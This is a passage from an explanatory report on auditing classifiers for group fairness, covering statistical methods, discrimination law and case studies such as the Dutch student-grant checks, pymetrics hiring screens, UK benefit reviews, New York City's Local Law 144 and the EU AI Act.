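An audit of 50 people would miss a doubling of the false positive rate, from 10% to 20%, 44% of the time. So a non-significant result in a group this small is not evidence that the classifier is fair. Even if the auditor observes five wrong flags among the 50, which matches the average rate, the 95% interval for the group's false positive rate runs from 4% to 21%. To conclude that the classifier is fair, the auditor has to show that even the upper end of the interval is acceptable.

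Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested how much group size matters by simulating patients with 16 diseases and comparing groups by 15 characteristics, such as income and insurance. The size of the gap correlated only moderately with how often a characteristic gave a significant result (rank correlation 0.56). Dividing each gap by its minimum detectable effect raised the correlation to 0.78. Whether an audit finds a significant disparity therefore depends partly on how well the auditor could measure the group. Roy and colleagues point out that an audit's output looks the same whether there is no disparity or the group was too small to test. An auditor can prevent this confusion by reporting the minimum detectable effect next to every result.

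If a group is too small, the auditor can sometimes pool it with related groups. For example, suppose a sample contains 15 young single parents from each of four districts. Each group is too small to test, but together they number 60. However, pooling can hide a problem in one district. If the true rate is 40% there and 10% in the other three, the pooled rate is 17.5%.

A compromise is partial pooling, which moves each group's observed rate towards the average. The weight on the group's own rate is

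true variance between groups / (true variance between groups + sampling variance).

For groups of 50 with rates around 10%, chance alone gives the observed rates a standard deviation of 4.2 points. If the true rates vary by the same amount, the weight on the observed rate is one half, and an observed rate of 24% becomes an estimate of 17%. If the true rates don't vary at all, as in the example with 200 fairly treated groups, the weight is zero and every estimate is 10%. The auditor can estimate the true variance from how much more the observed rates vary than they would by chance.

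Partial pooling therefore also corrects the exaggerated estimate for the worst group. But it shrinks real outliers as well as those produced by chance. If 199 groups are treated alike and one is treated much worse, partial pooling will pull that group's estimated rate most of the way back to the average. Singh and colleagues leave open how an auditor should plan sample sizes when many overlapping groups share information in this way.

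### Outcomes that nobody observed

A larger sample doesn't help if it lacks the true outcomes the auditor needs. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it gives them loans. Suppose a group has 1,000 applicants and the lender approves 600, of whom 540 repay. The auditor wants to know what share of creditworthy applicants the lender wrongly rejected. If none of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid, that share is 0%. If all of them would have, it is 400 out of 940, or 43%.

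To narrow this range, the lender has to approve some of the applicants it would have rejected. If it lends to 100 of the 400, chosen at random, and 60 repay while 40 default, the auditor can estimate that 240 of the 400 were creditworthy. The lender's rule then wrongly rejects 240 of 780 creditworthy applicants, or 31%. Allowing for sampling error, the figure is between 27% and 34%.

*Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback* (Das, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) looks for the cheapest way to do this. In its model, the auditor pays a small fee for each rejected applicant's file and a larger amount for each one who gets a loan and defaults. Its method studies one group at a time and gives test loans only to members of that group. Approving every rejected applicant until each group has enough people with each outcome would waste money on large groups while the auditor waits for members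 of small ones.

Das and colleagues' methods cost about half as much as the obvious approach on the Adult income data and a dataset of law students. The team also proves that, without further assumptions about the data, no method can manage with substantially fewer outcomes in the worst case. But the formal guarantee requires far too much data for most audits. It requires about 332,000 people with each outcome in each group to distinguish equal error rates from a gap of more than 10 percentage points between two groups with 95% confidence. In one set of experiments, the team capped this number at 1,000.

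A second method reduces defaults further by assuming that people's features follow a known type of distribution, such as a normal distribution, with a clear separation between those who would repay and those who wouldn't. The auditor can then infer each full distribution from the part that approved applicants show. The number of defaults no longer rises as the auditor demands more precision. In simulations that met these assumptions, the method led to far fewer defaults but underestimated the disparity by about 5 points. With real applicants, the auditor would have to rely most on the assumed distribution for people the lender knows little about.

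Both methods compare groups that the auditor has already listed. They also count only the lender's losses, although a default can harm the borrower too.

### Audits with a limited number of queries

An auditor who can only submit cases to the classifier sees its decisions but not the true outcomes, so such audits usually measure statistical parity. The simplest method is direct sampling, in which the auditor submits the cases of randomly chosen people from each group and compares the rates of positive decisions. To estimate the gap to within 5 points with 95% confidence, the auditor needs up to about 770 people from each group. For a margin of 1 point, the number rises to about 19,200, because halving the margin quadruples the number of people needed.

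Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, show how to use fewer queries if the auditor knows what type of model the operator uses and has plenty of data about the population. For example, suppose a lender approves everyone whose income is above some cutoff. If there are 1,024 possible cutoffs, the auditor can find the right one with ten queries by testing the middle of the remaining range each time. The auditor can then calculate each group's approval rate from its known incomes, without any more queries.

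The auditor keeps a list of all models consistent with the answers so far, and chooses each query to rule out as many of the relevant ones as possible. The audit can stop once all the remaining models have nearly the same disparity, even if the auditor hasn't identified which one is being audited. For linear classifiers and normally distributed attributes, the number of queries is roughly proportional to the number of attributes, if that is smaller than the number needed for direct sampling. But Yan and Zhang prove that for sufficiently complex types of model, there are populations in which no choice of queries does much better than direct sampling.

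In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) have the auditor submit one person from each protected group in each query, and the operator reveals only how the decisions compare. With two groups, the answer is +1 if only the first person gets a positive decision, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if both get the same decision. If the classifier approves 60% of men and 40% of women, the average answer is 0.2, however the auditor pairs them. The method learns a function, called a bias probe, that predicts these comparisons, and it submits only pairs on which the remaining candidate functions disagree. The auditor can infer both decisions from an answer of +1 or −1, but not from a 0, which could mean that both people got a positive decision or that neither did. The auditor therefore learns less about the model than by asking for each decision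 separately, which makes the model harder to copy.

Ajarra and Basu audited classifiers they had trained on the COMPAS data, a German credit dataset and a dataset of students. After 1,000 queries, the bias probes generally gave much smaller errors than direct sampling. They also usually did better than reconstructing the whole model, although reconstruction was almost exact when it picked the right model from a limited set of candidates. On the COMPAS data, the probes' error was about 0.002 percentage points, compared with 0.005 for Yan and Zhang's method. That difference doesn't matter in practice, because a dataset of several thousand defendants can't represent the wider population that precisely.

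The list of regions with large disparities is more useful for finding affected groups. On the COMPAS data, the probes found large disparities among defendants who weren't white and had several earlier arrests. On the student data, differences between the sexes were larger among students who had failed classes before or often went out.

As with any other search result, an auditor should submit new cases from these regions to the classifier before treating them as affected groups. Ajarra and Basu estimated the disparity at many values of each feature and ranked the features by the 90th percentile of those estimates. Random error spreads the estimates out and raises the 90th percentile, so a feature can rank high just because its estimates are noisy.

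Owners may change a model or its answers during or after an audit. Current guarantees cover only limited cases. For example, Yan and Zhang's method covers a later model if it is of the assumed type and agrees with all the earlier answers. A version of the bias-probe method covers answers that are each altered with a probability below one half, but it assumes that similar queries have similar true answers.

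## When a located disparity is discrimination, and what audits of systems in use have found

A confirmed disparity shows that a classifier treats a group worse, but the law may not count this as discrimination. A legal claim also needs a protected attribute or a proxy for one, a comparison with people in a similar position, and the lack of a good enough reason for the difference. All three are open to dispute in the case of the young single parents, whom the benefit office wrongly flags at a rate of 30%. Many laws prohibit age discrimination, but fewer protect single parents as such. Most single parents are women, however, so single parenthood may count as a proxy for sex.

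### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. If the office's classifier used sex as an input and gave women higher risk scores, European law would probably treat that as direct discrimination, whatever the developers intended. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The nearest American equivalents are disparate treatment, which usually requires intent, and disparate impact.

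Most disputes about classifiers concern indirect discrimination, because developers usually leave out protected attributes but other columns act as proxies for them. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Spain's worse pension terms for part-time workers were indirect sex discrimination, since more than 80% of those workers were women.

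Locating the group can make such a claim much stronger. Suppose again that all 600 young single parents are women. The false positive rate is then 11.3% for women and 8.7% for men, a gap that a court might consider minor. But if the complaint is about how the office treats young single parents, everyone at a disadvantage is a woman, although women are only half of the claimants. The Spanish case relied on this kind of figure, the share of women among the people at a disadvantage.

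Under EU law, an operator can justify indirect discrimination by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Detecting fraud is a legitimate aim. Suppose the classifier catches 500 fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 180 young single parents, while a version without family status would catch 490 and wrongly flag 60. The office would struggle to show that using family status was necessary.

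A similar question in American employment law is whether a less discriminatory procedure would serve the same business need. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, note that a statistical disparity can be enough to start an investigation even if it doesn't show that an employer broke the law. They add that a 2025 executive order has put the theory of disparate impact under scrutiny, with unclear consequences.

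### Groups that match no protected attribute

A search can find a group that no list of protected attributes covers, such as the pupils of one school. Under the International Baccalaureate's 2020 grading model, a strong pupil could lose marks because of their school's poor past results, which the pupil could not control.

The legal scholar Sandra Wachter argues for protecting groups created by algorithms in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022). Discrimination law mostly protects characteristics that people can't change or shouldn't have to. Wachter argues that membership in an algorithmic group is just as fixed in practice, because people don't know that they belong to it or what put them there. They are also unlikely to complain together, since they don't know who the other members are.

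The case for protecting only a limited list of groups starts from the purpose of discrimination law. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's *Born Free and Equal?* (2013) ties discrimination to socially salient groups, meaning groups whose membership affects how people treat one another in many areas of life. A black applicant may face the same disadvantage from employers, landlords and the police, whereas the pupils of one school may be disadvantaged by only a single model. Protecting every group would also be impractical. A detailed enough search will find a badly treated group for any imperfect classifier, so almost every error could count as discrimination, and operators couldn't know beforehand what the law required.

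European courts can't simply add grounds to a closed list. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that the EU's employment directive doesn't prohibit discrimination based on obesity as such, although obesity can sometimes count as a disability. Other provisions are open-ended. The European Convention on Human Rights prohibits discrimination on a list of grounds that ends with "other status", and Holstege and colleagues point to an article of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights that makes everyone equal before the law without listing any grounds. These provisions mainly bind public authorities, so pupils graded by a public body have a better chance of relying on them than applicants rejected by a private employer.

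The practical objection is convincing for a group such as "recently moved and has a new bank account", which nobody would have thought of before the search. It is much less convincing for schools, because anyone who built a grading model from schools' past results could have predicted which pupils it would harm. An auditor should report a harm like this even if it has no legal name.

### Comparing people with their nearest neighbours

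To test whether an employer or landlord discriminates, investigators have long sent pairs of applicants who are alike except for, say, their race. This is called situation testing. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an Implementation of Situation Testing for Discrimination Discovery and Prevention*, do something similar with existing records:

1. Pick a member of the protected group who received a bad decision.
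2. Find the k most similar people inside the group and the k most similar outside it, using only features that may legitimately affect the decision.
3. Subtract the share of bad decisions among the outsiders from the share among the members.
4. If the difference exceeds a chosen threshold, count this person as a possible victim of discrimination.

Suppose the person is a wrongly flagged young single parent, and k is 20. If the classifier flagged seven of the 20 most similar young single parents and two of the 20 most similar other claimants, the difference is 25 percentage points. Repeating the test for all 180 wrongly flagged young single parents would show which of them have the strongest individual cases, which can't be seen from a group average.

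With only 20 neighbours in each set, chance alone can produce a disparity. If both sets had a true rate of 10%, a difference of at least 10 points would still appear for about one person in five. The result also depends on which features are listed as legitimate. If the list includes a childcare supplement that mostly single parents receive, the nearest outsiders will be unusual people, or not very near. If it leaves out income, the neighbours may differ in a way that justifies the decision. The auditor has to choose the list by legal judgement, not by calculation.

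### FlipTest

Situation testing can't detect a neutral rule that disadvantages a group, because it compares people who already have the same legitimate features. FlipTest, which Black, Yeom and Fredrikson introduced in 2020, can detect such a rule. It maps each member of one group to a counterpart in the other and checks whether the decision changes. The mapping, called optimal transport, has to reproduce the other group's distribution of features while keeping the total change in features as small as possible.

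Suppose an employer accepts applicants with at least five years of experience. With one feature and five people in each group, optimal transport simply matches people by rank:

| Woman's experience | Decision | Matched man's experience | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | rejected | 3 years | rejected |
| 3 years | rejected | 4 years | rejected |
| 4 years | rejected | 6 years | accepted |
| 6 years | accepted | 7 years | accepted |
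| 8 years | accepted | 9 years | accepted |

Only the woman with four years of experience gets a different decision when mapped to the other group, so she is the only member of the flipset. A situation test would compare her with the man who also has four years and report no discrimination, because the employer rejected both. FlipTest shows that the cutoff on experience causes the difference, but it doesn't prove discrimination either, and the employer then has to justify the cutoff.

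The flipset can also reveal disparities that cancel out. Suppose that, of 100 women, mapping them to men would change 20 from rejected to accepted and another 20 from accepted to rejected. The employer accepts equal numbers of women and men, so the classifier satisfies statistical parity, but 40 women would get a different decision. To find out what these women have in common, Black and colleagues report which features the mapping changes most in each flipset, and how consistently it changes them in one direction.

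For realistic data, a neural network approximates the mapping, and a poor approximation can create meaningless flips. Even an exact mapping only pairs a woman with someone whose position among the men is similar to hers among the women, so it doesn't show what would have happened to her had she been a man.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) audits each decision separately, estimating how many points the proxies for a protected attribute add to or subtract from a person's score. For a classifier trained on the Adult income data, proxies for sex raised men's scores by 7.5 points on average and lowered women's by 8. This agrees with the gap in the classifier's decisions, but a proxy for sex can also be a legitimate predictor of income.

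### Bias, variance and noise

Whether a disparity was necessary depends partly on what the operator could have done about it. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide each group's expected error into three parts. For squared error, the parts simply add up:

group's error = noise + bias + variance.

Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the recorded features. Bias here is a statistical term, not a synonym for prejudice: it is the extra error that remains, however much data the developers use, because the model is too simple or has the wrong form. Variance is the extra error that comes from having trained on one particular sample and not another. The gap between two groups is then the sum of the gaps in each part. Invented figures for the benefit office might look like this:

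| | Young single parents | Everyone else | Gap | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 | Record more informative features |
| Bias | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | Use a more flexible model |
| Variance | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | Collect more training records |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | |

The developers estimate the variance by training the model on samples of increasing size and plotting each group's error. Suppose the error for young single parents is 0.25 with 1,000 training records, 0.23 with 4,000 and 0.22 with 16,000. Each fourfold increase halves the distance to 0.21, so more data of the same kind won't bring the error below that level. The remaining 0.21 is noise and bias, which are harder to separate. If several more flexible models level off at the same error, most of it is probably noise.

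Chen, Johansson and Sontag use this to argue against removing every disparity by constraining the model, because a constraint can equalise error rates by making predictions worse for the better-off group. If the cause is too little data or a missing feature, they recommend collecting it. Collecting more features can do harm, because it means asking people more intrusive questions. But noise doesn't automatically excuse the operator. If one extra question on the form would prevent half the wrong flags, an office that never asked it has a weak claim that the disparity was necessary.

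Like Bias Scan, the method treats the recorded outcomes as correct, so it can't reveal bias caused by investigating young single parents more often than other claimants.

### The Dutch student-grant checks

Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO checked whether students who received a grant for living away from home actually lived away from home. Its staff used a risk score from 0 to 180 to decide whom to investigate. The score was calculated by a simple rule, without machine learning, from type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents got higher scores. DUO scored more than 350,000 students, and the unequal treatment of students with a non-European migration background went unnoticed for over ten years.

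After people raised concerns, DUO asked the national statistics office, Statistics Netherlands, for figures on students' origins. Students counted as having a non-European background if they or at least one parent was born outside Europe. DUO received only totals for combinations of the three characteristics, not information about individuals. The totals were enough for a reliable comparison because the score had no other inputs, so weighting by group membership couldn't cause the error it did with the two benefit districts.

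The non-profit organisation Algorithm Audit used these totals in its original audit. Holstege and colleagues then tested whether a clustering tool could have found the problem without them. The tool starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which the decisions vary most. The team ran it on 80% of the records for 2014 and used the other 20% to test whether the clusters really differed. Of 214,599 students with a known risk category, it produced these clusters:

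| Cluster | Students | Labelled high-risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly far from parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, closer to parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The cluster with the most high-risk labels also had by far the largest share of students with a non-European background. If background made no difference within clusters, these figures would mean that the rule labelled about 28% of students with a non-European background high-risk, compared with 18% of others.

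The tool discovered little here, because it searched the same three columns that the rule used. It was bound to find students whom the rule scored highly, and anyone who read the rule could have described them. The link to migration background came from Statistics Netherlands. The clusters had to contain at least 5,000 students, which ruled out small groups. The tool would be more useful for a complicated classifier whose workings the auditor can't read. Holstege and colleagues say that it can't establish unlawful discrimination and that experts have to assess what it finds.

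The audit also does not show how often the rule was wrong, because DUO's manual reviews had established the truth for only 3,179 students. This gap mattered less to a claim of indirect discrimination than DUO's lack of a justification for the rule. In 2024 the education minister apologised on behalf of the government for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation. The American tax authority changed its selection methods after a similar finding about race, but that case involved no comparable apology or compensation.

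### Hiring tools that pass in aggregate

Bommasani and colleagues studied nearly 4.2 million job applications submitted between 2018 and 2022 and screened by the company pymetrics for 156 employers. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each employer, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from people chosen at random from its database. Applicants the classifier doesn't recommend are unlikely to reach a human.

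The researchers compared groups by self-reported race, using the usual American categories. They applied the federal employment regulator's four-fifths rule, under which a group suffers adverse impact if its selection rate is less than 80% of the most selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. They found no adverse impact when they combined all positions, as an earlier study by pymetrics had done. They then separately tested each position that had enough applicants, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit false alarms.

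| Applicants | Recommended, all positions | Ratio to white rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 0.5% |

The positions with adverse impact were popular, receiving 26% of black applicants' applications (39,986) and 15% of Asian applicants' applications (115,317). If these applications had been recommended at the same rate as those from the most selected group, the classifiers would have recommended another 11,513 from black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants. Grouping positions by occupation hid nearly all of the adverse impact, which remained only in architecture and engineering.

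The figures could be too high or too low. A position's most selected group often has the highest rate partly by luck, and the significance test doesn't correct for this. The test also checks whether the two rates are equal, not whether the true ratio is below 0.8, so a position with a true ratio of 0.85 can fail by chance. But most applicants didn't report their race, and the researchers had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 did. They think their results understate the total.

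The games can disadvantage people by race even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that her guess is that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, though they have no causal evidence. The employees used as examples may also not have been very diverse. The study doesn't establish that any employer broke the law, because the researchers couldn't tell how well the classifiers predicted job performance or whether a less discriminatory procedure was available. The result so far is a recommendation that regulators measure adverse impact separately for each position.

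The data also show that some people were rejected for every position they applied to, a group that no law lists as protected. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if each decision had been independent. Bommasani and colleagues point out that regulators may have no authority to investigate rejections that don't match a protected attribute. However, when pymetrics ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 of its models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant.

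This is at best suggestive evidence that sharing a vendor causes repeated rejection. Some applicants may be rejected repeatedly because they suit fewer jobs. The researchers compared their data with an experiment in which rejections by 108 companies looked independent, but that experiment used fictitious applicants designed to be equally appealing, which removes the most obvious reason for repeated rejection.

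Pooling the stages of a hiring process can hide disparities as much as pooling positions can. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports that women were 51.5% of the people registered with a public employment agency in Barcelona and 49.8% of those hired, which isn't a significant difference. But in shortlisting for jobs with mid-range salaries, the ratio between women's and men's shortlisting rates was 0.786, which is below four-fifths and highly significant. This was one of five disparities that did not appear in the overall hiring figures.

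### British benefit reviews

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to pick out risky requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. The DWP has compared groups with protected characteristics. This checks listed groups rather than searching for new ones. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal analysis that the campaigning charity Public Law Project obtained under freedom of information rules. The analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The DWP nevertheless saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment".

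Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the DWP hadn't done enough to understand the impact of machine learning, and the DWP promised to publish its analysis of bias (Public Law Project, *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*). The DWP has since published a fairness assessment of the advances model for April 2024 to March 2025, with statistics on protected groups.

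The DWP's main defence is that the model makes no decisions. Its assessment says that an employee reviews every request the model marks as high-risk, and that someone refused an advance can still ask again and get the benefit itself. Human review can prevent wrong refusals, but honest people whom the model flags more often still face more checks, and perhaps a delay when money is short. The DWP says it analyses whether legitimate requests are paid late, which is the right thing to measure. In August 2026 the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, ended its enquiry into the treatment of certain nationalities without further action.

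Much less is public about Targeted Case Reviews, a separate programme that checks existing Universal Credit claims. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch expects the programme to reach more than two million people by the end of the decade. The group complains that the DWP withholds or heavily redacts documents about the programme's data and equality protections. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) reports interviews with 22 claimants who had been through a review. These can show what a review is like, but not whether some groups are reviewed more often than others.

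In October 2026 a member of parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many referrals officials had upheld, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. The government gave none of these figures. It said that the DWP doesn't use such models to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. The DWP could still be using a model that marks a request as risky and passes it to an employee, so the answer doesn't establish whom the models single out, which is what matters for discrimination.

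### What the rules require auditors to compare

New York City has the most specific rule on group comparisons. Under its Local Law 144, employers may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the results are public. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), requires selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. An auditor who followed it would have found the disparity involving black men and white women in the gerrymandering example. The rule doesn't cover age, disability or family status, and it sets no minimum impact ratio.

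Auditors may leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and publish its size and rate. In the DCWP's worked example, the only combination below four-fifths is Native American women, with a ratio of 0.789. They are 17 of 2,571 applicants, so an auditor could leave them out. Leaving them out is statistically defensible, since selecting one more of them would have raised the ratio to 0.90, but the smallest groups can then go untested year after year. The example also pools applicants to several employers, and the same kind of pooling made the disparities in the pymetrics data disappear.

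The rule also applies only to tools in which a computer helps choose the inputs or their weights, so it would not cover a handwritten rule like DUO's.

Few employers seem to comply. *Applied and Filtered* reports that only 5% of the 391 employers researchers checked had posted an audit. In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The DCWP had received just two complaints, while the comptroller identified at least 17 potential violations among the companies examined (Hoodline, 2026). The DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists no plan to change the audit rule.

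The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it doesn't list the groups they must compare. Amendments in July 2026 postponed these duties for hiring and similar uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by then must comply only if someone substantially modifies them, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

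The amendments also let more organisations use sensitive data to look for bias. European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, such as ethnicity, religion and health. The original Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends it to organisations that use such systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, but doesn't require them to check for bias this way. They may process the data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or no longer need to keep it.

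An auditor would need the exception to compare ethnic groups but not to look for young single parents, because age and family status aren't special categories. One of the exception's conditions is that no other party may receive or access the data, which on its face prevents an operator from relying on Article 4a to give individual ethnicity records to an outside auditor. The Dutch arrangement avoids this problem because the statistics office can link the records itself and release only totals.
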